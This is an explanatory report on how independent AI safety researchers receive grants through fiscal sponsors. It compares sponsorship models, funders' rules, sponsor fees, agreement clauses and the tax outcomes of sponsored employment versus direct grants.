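# Fiscal sponsorship for independent AI safety researchers and projects

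## What fiscal sponsorship is and when a grant requires it

Fiscal sponsorship is an arrangement in which a charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. The charity is the fiscal sponsor, and the researcher or team it funds is the sponsored project. In the United States the sponsor is normally a 501(c)(3) public charity, meaning an organisation that is exempt from income tax and has enough public support, or qualifies on some other ground, not to be classed as a private foundation. The arrangement is also common outside AI safety. NYLPI's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide from a New York public-interest law group, lists typical users, including short-lived charitable projects, groups with no back office, and individuals such as independent filmmakers who want grants for a single piece of work.

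The United States has no official register of fiscal sponsors. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise*, any 501(c)(3) organisation can act as one, and the annual return that charities file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has no question about whether they do. The article reports on a 2022–2023 survey sent to 696 known sponsors. The 100 that replied managed more than $2.6 billion for over 12,000 projects.

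A typical case from AI safety appears in the public grants table of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations for a few large donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $258,000 for "General support of research led by John Wentworth", who works independently on the theory of AI alignment. The table lists the receiving charity as Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong. Lightcone therefore receives the donor's grant and must account for it. Because the donor gives the money for a named purpose, Lightcone would ordinarily hold it as a restricted fund, which a charity may spend only on that purpose. Wentworth does the research, but legally he has received nothing until Lightcone spends the money on his work.

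### Model A and Model C

Lawyers label the kinds of fiscal sponsorship by letter, following a scheme that the attorney Gregory Colvin set out in the 1990s. Two of these kinds are relevant to this report.

Under Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor. The sponsor owns the project's money and anything it buys, and the people who work on the project are the sponsor's employees. According to *Fiscal Sponsor*, a City of San Diego guide, the sponsor is liable for the project's unpaid bills and loans, and for any injury, property damage or copyright infringement the project causes. The sponsor also files the payroll tax returns.

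Under Model C, or pre-approved grant sponsorship, the project stays legally separate from the sponsor. It may be a company, an informal association or one person. The sponsor receives donations and regrants them to the project, which then owns the money. The project hires its own staff, files its own taxes and is liable for its own debts. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives the example of an arts foundation that accepts donations for an art therapy programme and then formally grants them to the group that runs it. The group works independently and sends the foundation an expense report every quarter. Sponsors usually charge lower fees than under Model A and provide less administrative help.

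Under Model A, Wentworth would be an employee of Lightcone, and a computer bought with the grant would belong to Lightcone. Under Model C, he would be Lightcone's grantee and would have to handle his own tax return. SFF's table lists only the recipient, so an outsider cannot tell from it which arrangement applies to his grant or any other. A researcher who wants the same arrangement as a colleague would need to ask the colleague for the agreement.

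Model A also confuses people about who is acting for whom. Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* points out that the people who lead a project are often also the sponsor's authorised agents. A project lead who signs a contract as the sponsor's agent binds the sponsor.

### Discretion and control

Under either model, the sponsor has to keep authority over the money. A US donor can deduct a gift to a charity but not a gift to a private person. If a charity promised in advance to pass every dollar to a particular researcher, the IRS could treat it as a conduit and the donation as a gift to the researcher. The charity would also risk its own tax exemption. In Revenue Ruling 68-489 (1968), the IRS accepted that a charity may fund an organisation that isn't tax-exempt if the project serves the charity's own exempt purposes, the charity keeps control and discretion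 over how the recipient uses the funds, and it has records to prove the use was charitable.

The Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information*, written for its applicants, requires three things in a sponsorship agreement. The agreement must verify that the project furthers the sponsor's exempt purposes, preferably through a decision of the sponsor's board, and it must include termination provisions. It must also state that the sponsor retains "complete discretion and control" over the funds and has no legal duty to distribute them for the project's benefit.

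The sponsor must still use the money for the purpose to which it is restricted, such as "research led by John Wentworth". A sponsor that ignored the restriction would be in trouble with the donor and possibly with the state's attorney general. But the researcher has no enforceable claim to the balance of the account. The sponsor may refuse an expense that it thinks is not charitable, or stop paying altogether, and an agreement that took this power away would defeat the purpose of having a sponsor.

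An applicant can run the checks that Nonprofit Law Blog recommends to funders for free before a funder does. These include reading the sponsor's articles and bylaws to see whether the project fits the sponsor's mission, looking up the sponsor's current 501(c)(3) status in the IRS's online search tool, and confirming that the sponsor is registered with the state.

### Why some donors will not pay a person directly

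Anyone, including Tallinn, may give money to a researcher as a private gift. Giving becomes difficult once the donor has put the money into a tax-favoured vehicle.

One such vehicle is the private foundation, a charity that typically gets its money from one family or company. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* states that a foundation's grant to an individual for travel, study or a similar purpose is a "taxable expenditure" unless the grant is of a permitted kind and the foundation chooses recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, under a procedure the IRS has approved in advance. Scholarships and fellowships are permitted. According to an older IRS training text, so are grants to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or improve a scientific skill, which would cover most independent research. If a grant breaks the rules, the foundation must pay an initial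 tax of 20% of the amount.

This is less of a barrier for a foundation that pays individuals regularly because, according to the same training text, one approval covers all later grants as long as the programme does not materially change. But any grant the foundation awards before approval is taxable, even if everything else is in order. A foundation that has never funded individuals is unlikely to seek approval for one alignment researcher, and it will ask for a public charity to pay the researcher instead.

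If a researcher sets up a company to receive a grant, a private foundation still faces extra requirements, because it must generally exercise what the tax code calls expenditure responsibility when it funds an organisation that is not a public charity. The foundation must make an inquiry before the grant, sign a written agreement limiting the use of the money, collect reports on the spending, and report the grant to the IRS. These requirements do not apply to grants to ordinary public charities.

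The rules for donor-advised funds are stricter than those for foundations. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, and section 4966 of the tax code taxes any distribution from one to a natural person. Unlike foundations, donor-advised funds have no procedure for getting such grants approved in advance. They can pay companies and other non-charities, but only for a charitable purpose and with expenditure responsibility, and many providers choose not to. According to *Why self fund your regranting*, a 2026 post by Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform, most donor-advised funds support only established 501(c)(3) charities, so an independent researcher has to find a sponsor first.

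Neither set of restrictions applies when a public charity spends its general funds. It can make a grant to an individual if the grant serves its charitable purpose and it keeps proper records. This is why several of the funders below can pay researchers without a sponsor.

### What each funder can pay to an individual

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the strictest rule. According to its general FAQ, last updated on 4 March 2026, individuals must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. For SFF's 2026 round, non-profit teams also needed to have charity status already, or a host or sponsor that had it. The only alternative is to apply as a company, which must be incorporated, have a bank account and generally be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia.

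The timing of SFF grants matters more than the rule on individuals, because a sponsor has to take on a project months before it has any money, and the project may never receive any. A round takes six to eight months from announcement to recommendations. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, with recommendations due in September and payment by the end of the year. SFF also makes faster awards, called Speculation Grants. Most recipients have the funds within a month of approval, although checks by a donor-advised fund can add one to three months. This suggests that some of the money still passes through donor-advised funds, which would be enough to explain the rule on individuals. SFF does not pay grants itself, so whichever entity sends the grant sets the reporting requirements.

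**Coefficient Giving**, the largest funder in the field, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, pays individuals, and whether an applicant needs a sponsor depends on the programme and the size of the grant. Its clearest guidance is in the *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million can go to individuals or founding teams that have not set up an entity. For seed grants of $2 million to $20 million, founders should have a legal entity or be ready to set one up quickly, either directly or through a 501(c)(3) fiscal sponsor. Applicants outside the US may wait longer or face extra requirements.

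Smaller sums are also available. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes a programme that offers everything from small grants for individuals to multi-year grants for organisations, but it pays for training, events and communication and is not primarily for technical research. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding*, which lists the programmes open in late 2026, adds career development funding for study and retraining. A lone researcher who already has a technical agenda does not fit neatly into any of these programmes, and a sponsor would not solve this problem because it comes from what the programmes fund.

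The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the standard recommendation for independent researchers seeking grants, no longer takes applications, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards. In August 2026, EA Funds announced its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, and individuals can apply to it directly. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, rarely more than $300,000, with applications always open.

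Paying individuals directly has also caused problems, mostly for the funder. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head of the old fund lists grants to individuals among the unusual, legally complex cases that took disproportionate staff time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Applicants could also face delays. An earlier notice, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, asked individuals and non-charities to allow extra time for an answer. EA Funds is working on smoother procedures for the new fund, which has not yet published figures on its speed.

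Manifund, formally named Manifold for Charity, is a 501(c)(3) public charity. It hosts public proposals and also gives budgets to "regrantors", experts who choose what to fund. According to its FAQ, regrants can go to registered charities and individuals, and sometimes to companies after further checks. Individuals do not need to bring their own fiscal sponsor.

It is harder to say whether Manifund is a fiscal sponsor, since it uses the term loosely. It tells donors that it will "handle all the fiscal sponsorship logistics", and has described the 5% it asks of large donors as a "fiscal sponsorship fee". In practice, it takes a deductible donation, reserves the right to veto the grant, gets an agreement signed and transfers the money. This is close to Model C, for one grant at a time. It is not Model A, since the services it advertises to regrantors don't include employing the researcher or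 running payroll. Manifund also isn't listed as the receiving charity in any row of SFF's 2026 table, so a past grant on Manifund may not provide the sponsor needed for an SFF application.

In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that receives Wentworth's grant, launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share applications and split the cost of grants. It planned to distribute around $20 million in its first round, with recommendations due in late October, and to hold a round every three months after that. Tallinn is one of the funders, and the old Long-Term Future Fund is spending much of its remaining balance through the platform.

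Individuals may apply without a sponsor. If the platform's staff decide the work is charitable, they provide the sponsorship themselves. If not, the applicant can still be considered, but only for money from funders who can make non-charitable grants. Payment can go through a nonprofit for charitable donations, or through a limited liability company that signs a contract with the recipient. For its earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone Infrastructure used an outside sponsor, Hack Club Bank, for successful applicants who needed one.

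Location can still be an obstacle. Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, warned that sending grants to Russia or India is close to impossible. An Indian researcher replied that India's law on foreign contributions exempts payment for services, so a research contract with the company might work instead of a grant. Habryka thought this was a fair point and promised to look into it.

### How often SFF's grants go to another organisation

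SFF's table lists both the project and the receiving charity, so it gives a rough measure of how common the practice is. The 2026 round has 115 rows. The count below treats a row as paid to another organisation if the receiving charity appears to be separate from the named project. It ignores differences in suffixes such as "Inc.", and it puts universities that host their own labs or events on a separate line.

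| Relation of the receiving charity to the named project | Rows |
|---|---|
| The same organisation | 56 |
| Another organisation | 44 |
| A university hosting the project | 7 |
| Apparently the legal name behind a trading name | 4 |
| The parent or an affiliate of the project | 4 |

Another organisation thus receives the money in 38% of the rows. These 44 rows cover 43 projects, as AISafety Info appears twice.

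An organisation can receive a grant under a different name without being sponsored. Edge City, for instance, receives its grant as Edge Institute, Inc., and the purpose is listed only as "General support". All four apparent trading names have that wording, whereas each of the 44 has "General support of" something. The wording is a useful clue but not conclusive, because five of the 44 may not be sponsored. Non-Trivial Ventures (paid through Leaf, Inc.), Technology Strategy Roleplay (through the Transformative Futures Foresight Institute) and Softmax (through The Analogue Group) could each be one organisation under two names. Founders Pledge and Better Giving, which receive one grant each, may be donation intermediaries that forward money to a charity elsewhere. Without these five, the count falls to 39, or about a third of the table.

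Ashgro, a charity that specialises in sponsoring AI safety projects, accounts for six of the 44 rows. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative has five, including one for a laboratory at the University of Chicago, so even a university group sometimes prefers an outside charity. Epistea has four, through its Czech and American entities. Twenty organisations appear only once. Many of these do their own research or run their own programmes, and seem to host another group's project as a sideline.

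The grants range from $4,000 to almost $3 million (for Oath Technologies, through Convergent Research), so sponsorship is not confined to small or temporary projects. James Payor, sponsored by the Good Forever Foundation, and Petr Salaba, sponsored by Epistea, are the only individuals named as grantees. Neither could have applied alone under SFF's rules, so the share of sponsored grants is probably higher here than at a funder that pays individuals directly.

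## Choosing a sponsor, a direct grant or a new organisation

The choice depends partly on the funder. An individual applying to SFF needs a sponsor or a company, while the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund and Lightcone Commons accept individuals without either. The choice also depends on the size of the budget, how long the work will last, how many people it employs and where they live.

A direct grant is usually the simplest option for one researcher with a single grant from a funder that pays individuals. No sponsor takes a percentage or has to approve purchases such as a laptop. But the researcher has to handle the tax on the grant alone, and has no employer to provide health insurance or sponsor a visa. Direct grants work less well for teams, because one member would have to receive everyone's money, pay the others and answer to the funder for all of it.

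An academic can often have their university receive the grant. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) works with many university groups. In a past call for applications, it offered selected groups free help with things that are hard to do through a university, such as buying equipment, software and food, and hiring experts to support the research.

### Starting a charity

To start a US charity, the founders form a nonprofit corporation under state law, which is fairly quick, and then apply to the IRS for 501(c)(3) status using Form 1023 or the shorter Form 1023-EZ. An organisation can use the short form only if it expects to take in no more than $50,000 a year for the next three years and owns no more than $250,000 in assets. In 2025 the IRS charged $275 for the short form and $600 for the full one.

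The $50,000 limit excludes most full-time research. A one-year grant of $150,000, the top of the Transformative AI Fund's typical range, is three times the limit, so a charity expecting one would need the full form.

The wait for 501(c)(3) status matters more than the fee. One commenter on *EA orgs’ legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*, a LessWrong post about the drawbacks of sponsorship, thought that getting this status took about four extra hours of work and several months of waiting. Another replied that it may be that easy for people who know what they are doing. The four-hour estimate also excludes later work, such as running a board, managing payroll and filing the annual IRS return.

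A charity that applies within 27 months of the end of the month it formed in can have its exemption backdated to its formation, according to OpenGrants' *Fiscal Sponsorship for Grant Seekers*. This helps donors who are willing to wait. The exemption would have come too late for SFF's 2026 round, but a non-profit team could have used a sponsor for that round and moved to its own charity later.

These forms are also useful only for getting US status. A team in London or Prague could register a charity at home, but might still need an American sponsor to receive money from donor-advised funds.

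### Starting a company, and whether to do it early

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that far more people should consider one, because online services such as Stripe Atlas can set up a company in a couple of hours, whereas a nonprofit seemed at least ten times as painful. The commenter also saw having to sell something that customers value as a useful discipline. Many founders may never have considered this option. Another commenter had asked two or three people, including a nonprofit director and a lawyer, for advice on the legal structure of an organisation that would not seek profit, and had no note of anyone suggesting a public benefit corporation.

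A public benefit corporation is a good option for a team that expects to sell software or take investment. A sponsor cannot pass charitable money into a business for its owners' profit, so the team should think about its structure before it raises donations. A company is less useful to a researcher whose output is papers. Donors can't deduct gifts to it, and its quick setup doesn't help if the funder wants a charity.

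The main reasons to incorporate early, as a charity or a company, are control and cost. The founders answer to their own board and can set their own policies on hiring and spending. They also avoid a sponsor's fee, which grows with the budget, while much of the cost of running a small charity is fixed. A new charity can buy bookkeeping and other help from an agency such as Impact Ops, which does not act as a sponsor.

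Ashgro's *FAQs* describe setting up a charity as complex, expensive and time-consuming, and often not worth it for small or temporary projects. Ashgro has an interest in saying this because it sells the alternative, but the LessWrong post reaches a similar view despite being much more critical of sponsorship. Its author once ran a small, time-limited project that Lightcone sponsored, and expects sponsorship to keep making sense for short projects and as a launching pad. The post mainly objects to several large organisations sharing one legal entity.

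A six-month project that applied for its own tax-exempt status could spend most of that time waiting for the IRS to decide. A team of five with funding for three years could reasonably start with a sponsor and apply for its own status in the first year.

### Comparing sponsors

Three sponsors that work on AI safety publish their fees in some detail. Ashgro generally offers Model A sponsorship. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes a smaller service, in which the research nonprofit hosts a handful of outside teams alongside its own work. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* describes the most extensive service of the three, from a large research organisation.

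Anti Entropy, a charity that helps other nonprofits with operations, runs SparkWell, a programme for projects that intend to become independent within 6 to 24 months. Players Philanthropy Fund is a generalist sponsor with 600 projects, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*. Epistea, based in Prague, supports projects worldwide but considers itself a good fit for those in the EU. Its *Announcing a new organization* lists a research group on the alignment of complex systems and an AI alignment summer school among the projects it supports.

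The listing *AI Safety Research Accelerator* describes a programme in Cambridge, UK, that offers participants sponsorship by Meridian, a local organisation. Applications closed on 12 April 2026, so anyone who did not take part would need to ask Meridian whether it will host them. *Founder Toolkit*, a list of resources last updated in March 2026, describes Beacon, which is newer, as offering administrative support to researchers who work on catastrophic risk.

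In the table, "ask" marks a term to settle with the sponsor directly.

| Sponsor | Fee | Charged on | Minimum size | Services | Typical projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% | Project revenue | Ask | Employment, accounting, legal and tax compliance, online balance | Independent researchers with a grant; new teams of about five |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | Project spending | $100,000 a year | Pay, filings, bookkeeping, regular reports | AI safety and governance research programmes |
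| Rethink Priorities | From 14% | Ask | Ask | Employment, accounting, recruitment, visas, events, help with grant applications | New organisations with staff to hire |
| SparkWell | 7% | Funds raised or received | Ask | Bookkeeping, company card, mentoring, help becoming independent | Early-stage projects, such as AI Safety Brazil |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% | Monthly deposits | $30,000 a year | Ask | Charitable projects of almost any kind |
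| BERI | Ask | Ask | Ask | Finance, HR, grant administration, compliance | University groups and existential risk projects |
| Epistea | Ask | Ask | Ask | Payments, accounting, travel, visas, events | Projects in the EU |
| Meridian | Ask | Ask | Ask | Sponsorship, with possible workspace and visa support | Participants in its accelerator |
| Beacon | Ask | Ask | Ask | Administrative support | Researchers on catastrophic risk |

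Some sponsors serve a narrower group. According to Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative is a Model A sponsor for student-led AI safety teams at Harvard and MIT. *Founder Toolkit* also lists the AI Alignment Foundation, which offers independent researchers both grants and sponsorship.

Ashgro's fee is low for Model A. OpenGrants, citing a February 2025 fact sheet based on the survey of 100 sponsors, gives US averages of 12% of project revenue for Model A and 7% for Model C. The most common range among the 376 sponsors in Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts* is 5–10%. More of those sponsors practise Model C than Model A, which probably explains why the range is lower than the Model A average.

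### What the fee comes to on $150,000

A percentage of revenue and the same percentage of spending give different fees. If Convergence charges 7% of what a project spends, and the $150,000 grant has to cover both the spending and the fee, the project can spend $150,000 ÷ 1.07, or about $140,200. The fee is the remaining $9,800, about 6.5% of the grant. Rethink Priorities does not state what its 14% applies to, so the table below gives both possibilities. Figures are rounded to the nearest $100.

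| Sponsor and fee | Fee on a $150,000 grant | Left to spend | Grant needed to spend $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro, 5% of revenue | $7,500 | $142,500 | $157,900 |
| Ashgro, 10% of revenue | $15,000 | $135,000 | $166,700 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund, 6% of deposits | $9,000 | $141,000 | $159,600 |
| Convergence, 7% of spending | $9,800 | $140,200 | $160,500 |
| SparkWell, 7% of funds received | $10,500 | $139,500 | $161,300 |
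| Rethink Priorities, 14% if on spending | $18,400 | $131,600 | $171,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, 14% if on revenue | $21,000 | $129,000 | $174,400 |

The last column is the useful one for a grant application, because a researcher who asks only for what the work costs will not have enough after the sponsor takes its share. The remaining money also has to cover employer payroll taxes and benefits.

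Under Model A, the sponsor charges its fee to its own restricted fund, which holds the project's money, as Nonprofit Law Blog explains. The project therefore receives no invoice. If a project leaves early, a sponsor that charges on revenue may already have taken its percentage of unspent money, while one that charges on spending has not.

The $150,000 also has to meet Convergence's minimum of $100,000 a year. It does if the project spends it in one year, but not if it spreads the money over two years, at $75,000 a year.

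Sponsors' prices differ mostly because some offer more services, which take more staff time, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory. All three AI safety sponsors that publish their fees handle the accounts and pay people. Rethink Priorities also runs hiring rounds, supports visa applications and organises events. By the end of 2025 it had completed 16 hiring rounds for its projects and recruited 42 of the 114 staff who joined those projects. The director of Epoch, a research organisation it used to sponsor, says the team saved hundreds of hours of work. This testimonial comes from Rethink Priorities' own website, but the claim is plausible for an organisation that was hiring quickly. A lone researcher has no hiring rounds to run, so would get much less for the extra money.

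A sponsor with a low fee can cost more overall if it charges separately for payroll or insurance, as OpenGrants points out. The fee may also be too low to pay for the service. Center for Effective Philanthropy's *As Fiscal Hosting Expands, What Philanthropy Should Know* describes sponsors that take on large legal and financial responsibilities for modest fees. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023), the full report of the 100-sponsor survey, found that about half of sponsors with expenses under $10 million did not recover their costs. Such sponsors depend on grants or other income of their own.

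### Getting accepted

Having a grant lined up does not guarantee a place with a sponsor. In one year, the sponsors that Petkeviciute and colleagues surveyed took on 1,944 new projects and turned away 897. Over a quarter had temporarily stopped accepting projects, and 80% of those cited a lack of capacity. The survey covers all kinds of US charitable work and is a few years old, so the ratio may differ for AI safety projects today.

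Convergence Analysis promises a yes or no within two weeks of an introductory call. It looks for programmes that have strong funding prospects and can start within six months. It takes a limited number and warns that refusals are often due to capacity. SFF applicants may wait most of a year and receive nothing, so they should discuss timing on the introductory call.

By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects. The ratio of about 8% is not an acceptance rate, because an expression of interest is a first enquiry, and some of the people who sent one may have failed to get funding or found another sponsor. The 15 may also include internal projects that never applied, since Rethink Priorities' *Announcing Special Projects* describes a team that supported both internal and outside projects.

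The trend is still discouraging for applicants. In about April 2024, Rethink Priorities had counted 66 expressions of interest and 11 projects. By the later count, it had received another 129 expressions of interest but had only four more projects. The team had five staff at both dates.

Rethink Priorities' sponsored projects also tend to be large. *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* mentions seven projects with total forecast spending of $6.45 million in 2024, an average of about $920,000 each. A single researcher with $150,000 would be unusual there, whereas Ashgro describes an independent technical researcher with a grant as a strong candidate.

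### Whether a sponsor adds credibility

Some people who work for sponsors argue that a respected sponsor makes a new project more credible. A new project has no financial history, and OpenGrants notes that some funders prefer sponsored applicants because the sponsor can supply audited accounts.

A commenter on the LessWrong post thought this was partly a problem, because a sponsored project can call itself an organisation without its founders having shown that they can manage the paperwork and costs of running a legal entity. The commenter accepted that this would do no harm if everyone understood sponsorship and checked who was behind a project, but thought most people would not bother.

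For *Considering Barriers to Funding Fiscal Sponsorship*, Zettas, Ely and Andersson (2026) interviewed 68 leaders of sponsors and sponsored projects. The leaders said that funders often see sponsored projects as less legitimate and misunderstand what the sponsor does. They also said that funders resisted paying the sponsor's costs when the budget called them fees. These are the impressions of people who want funders to behave differently, and they concern US philanthropy in general. About a third of the grants in SFF's 2026 table went through a sponsor, so SFF at least is used to the arrangement.

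The commenter and the interviewees could both be right, since a casual reader of a project's website may be impressed by things that a grantmaker examines more closely. A sponsor's name is evidence about a project's finances, but about little else. Convergence Analysis, for example, assesses a project's charitable purpose, its funding and its fit with Convergence's mission, but these checks are not a review of the research. A project can avoid most of the confusion by naming its sponsor on its website and explaining the relationship in a sentence.

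That confusion can lead grantees to overlook a suspicious payment. The LessWrong post's writer once received a grant payment from a company called North Dimension and did not question the name, which differed from the funder's, because sponsored projects had made such mismatches seem normal. North Dimension turned out to be a shell company that the founder of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, had set up to open a bank account for customers' deposits.

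### Questions to ask before signing

OpenGrants advises negotiating the exit terms before the fee, and several of the questions below come from its guide.

- What does the sponsor charge its fee on, and when? Does it return any of the fee if the project leaves with money unspent?
- What costs extra? According to Players Philanthropy Fund's own FAQ, some projects pay other filing charges on top of the 6%. Social Good Fund, another generalist, charges 8% for Model A plus $29 a month, and up to 20% on government grants.
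- Will the researcher be an employee, a contractor or a grantee, and can the sponsor arrange this in the country where the researcher lives?
- Who approves spending, how long does it take, and what kinds of expense has the sponsor refused before?
- Can the project lead see the balance online? Only about a third of the sponsors that Petkeviciute and colleagues surveyed allowed this.
- Will the sponsor sign before the funder decides, and does the project owe anything if the grant falls through?
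- Who owns the code, data and papers, both now and after the project leaves?
- How much notice does either side have to give, what can the project take with it, and how much may the sponsor hold back for unpaid bills?
- Can the project see the sponsor's latest accounts, and does the sponsor keep project money separate from its own operating cash?

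## How money, employment and visas work under a sponsor

Suppose a researcher applies to SFF for $150,000 through a Model A sponsor, which will employ the researcher if the grant is awarded. Most of the contract terms below come from the *'Model A' Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* (2023), published by Social Impact Commons, a membership body for sponsors. Sponsors change the details, so the template is best used for comparison with a real draft.

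### The path of a grant

1. The researcher and the sponsor sign an agreement. The sponsor decides whether to accept the project, often by a vote of its board. Raft Foundation's *How we work* sets out one sponsor's procedure: an application, a meeting, board approval, a final review of the contract and then signature. Waiting for a board meeting can hold this up, so the researcher should start well before SFF's deadline.

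2. The researcher writes the application, which names the sponsor as the receiving charity. The sponsor checks the wording and the budget before it goes in, so the researcher should ask how many days this takes. SFF accepts one application per applicant in each round. BERI received five grants in the 2026 round, so the limit evidently doesn't stop a sponsor from appearing on several applications.

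3. SFF's recommenders choose the project, and the entity that will pay the grant then checks the sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund puts the usual wait for a charity at about 20 business days from approval, plus the one to three months that a donor-advised fund's checks can add. A researcher who plans to leave a job should allow for about four months without pay.

4. The sponsor receives the money, takes its fee ($15,000 at 10%) and holds the other $135,000 in a restricted fund. Under the template, any interest goes to the sponsor's general operations. If a promised grant is late, the sponsor may advance money against it, but has no obligation to.

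5. The sponsor and the researcher agree on an annual budget. A budget that departs from what the funder approved can cause delay, because the funder may have to consent to the change.

6. The sponsor offers an employment contract or a contractor agreement. It has the final say on which, since it is liable if it gets this wrong. Hiring takes longest when the researcher needs a visa or lives in a country where the sponsor has no entity.

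7. The researcher approves each expense and the sponsor pays it. Only the sponsor's authorised signatory can sign contracts, and under the template any other contract is void. A researcher who needs a large amount of computing power should therefore send the cloud provider's terms to the sponsor well before the experiments start.

8. The sponsor sends the researcher regular financial reports. If the entity that paid the grant also wants a report, the researcher can describe the work while the sponsor supplies the accounts.

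9. Unspent money stays in the restricted fund, and the researcher can't take it as a bonus. If the grant has an end date, the funder may have to agree to an extension. If the project leaves, the template provides for the balance to go to another public charity that will continue the work. But if the project has been inactive for 12 months, or its contacts have ignored the sponsor for three, the sponsor may end the agreement and put the money to any use that charity law permits.

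### The main clauses of the agreement

The template is written for a group, and a steering committee signs the agreement with the sponsor. The project lead only confirms having read it. The committee oversees the lead and holds the project's rights under the contract, including the right to leave. A lone researcher has no committee. Stanford Law School's sample documents include a Model A agreement for a single project manager, but the person who has to enforce such an agreement against the sponsor may also be the sponsor's employee. Having two or three colleagues act as a committee would make this less awkward.

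**Control of funds.** The sponsor's board has final authority, but under the template the lead and the committee decide strategy. The sponsor may intervene if a plan endangers its charitable status, breaks its written policies or exposes it to undue legal or reputational risk, but it must discuss the matter with the project first. Reputational risk is the vaguest of these grounds, so a team that plans to publish working attacks on commercial AI models should ask before signing whether the sponsor would object.

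The template also makes the relationship exclusive, so a project could not use an American sponsor for one grant and a European sponsor for another without changing the exclusivity clause.

**Intellectual property and equipment.** While the agreement lasts, the sponsor owns the project's equipment, name and logo, and the copyright in its code and papers. The sponsor also registers the website. This may matter little to a researcher who publishes everything openly, as long as the sponsor agrees in advance to open licences. It matters more to a team that may later build a product from its code.

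Under Model C, by contrast, the grantee usually keeps the property. The Council on Foundations' *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement template (Model C)* (2026) does this by default, but includes an optional clause that would hold the property for the project's charitable purposes instead. Filmmakers commonly choose Model C because they want to own their films, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Films*.

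**Hiring and dismissal.** Staff are at-will employees of the sponsor, so it can dismiss them without giving a reason, within the limits of employment law. The lead chooses whom to hire, but the sponsor must approve every hiring, disciplinary and dismissal decision. The sponsor must ask the committee for advice before removing the lead, but it does not have to follow that advice.

**Insurance.** The sponsor provides general liability insurance, and its directors' and officers' policy covers the committee. The project pays for any extra cover its activities need. Raft usually charges a project $300 or less for liability insurance. Nonprofit Law Blog explains that someone suing over the project's work will ordinarily sue only the sponsor. But the sponsor may charge a settlement and its own staff time to the project's fund, so an expensive dispute could use up a grant even though the researcher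 personally owes nothing.

**Termination.** The agreement runs for 24 months and then renews every year. Either side can end it with 60 days' written notice. After a serious breach, the side at fault has 30 days to fix it before the other can end the agreement.

### What the researcher takes home

The $135,000 in the restricted fund has to cover the salary and the employer's payroll tax. Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* lists 2026 rates of 6.2% for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare. The employer and the employee each pay both, a total of 7.65% each. The Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings, and this researcher earns less than that. With no benefits, the highest salary the fund can support is $135,000 ÷ 1.0765, or about $125,400.

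A self-employed person pays both the employer and employee shares of Social Security and Medicare taxes. The combined 15.3% rate applies to 92.35% of net profit, according to Credit Karma's *what is self employment tax*. On a direct grant of $150,000 with no expenses, the self-employment tax is about $21,200.

| | Employee of a sponsor | Self-employed, direct grant |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $150,000 | $150,000 |
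| Sponsor's fee at 10% | $15,000 | None |
| Employer's payroll tax | $9,600 | None |
| Salary or profit | $125,400 | $150,000 |
| Employee's payroll tax or self-employment tax | $9,600 | $21,200 |
| Left before income tax | $115,800 | $128,800 |

The direct grant leaves the researcher about $13,000 more, almost entirely because there is no sponsor's fee. If the fee were 5%, the difference would be about $6,600. Income tax would narrow the difference by about $3,400 at a marginal rate of 24%, because the self-employed researcher has about $14,000 more taxable income even after deducting half of the self-employment tax.

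In return for the fee, the sponsor runs payroll, withholds income tax and does the accounting. A self-employed researcher has to make estimated tax payments during the year and may want an accountant, who would probably charge far less than $13,000 for one person's tax return. The template charges benefits to the project, so a health plan costing $10,000 would reduce the salary to about $116,100. The employee does not pay tax on the value of the plan, and an employer's plan may be better than one the researcher could buy alone. For someone with a family or a medical condition, that could be worth more than the fee.

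### When a direct grant counts as self-employment income

The comparison assumes that the direct grant is pay for work. Some grants are instead fellowships, which are subject to income tax but not self-employment tax. Under the test in the IRS's *Fulbright grants*, a fellowship supports the recipient's study, training or research, is not payment for past, present or future services, and benefits the recipient more than the funder. A grant to spend a year learning interpretability would probably pass, while one that requires the researcher to deliver a particular benchmark to the funder looks like pay for services, and much independent research falls between the two.

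If the $150,000 is a fellowship, the researcher receives all of it before income tax, $34,200 more than the sponsor's employee. But according to the same IRS guidance, the full amount of a fellowship is taxable for a recipient who is not studying for a degree, whereas a self-employed researcher can deduct business expenses such as computing, which matters if those expenses are large.

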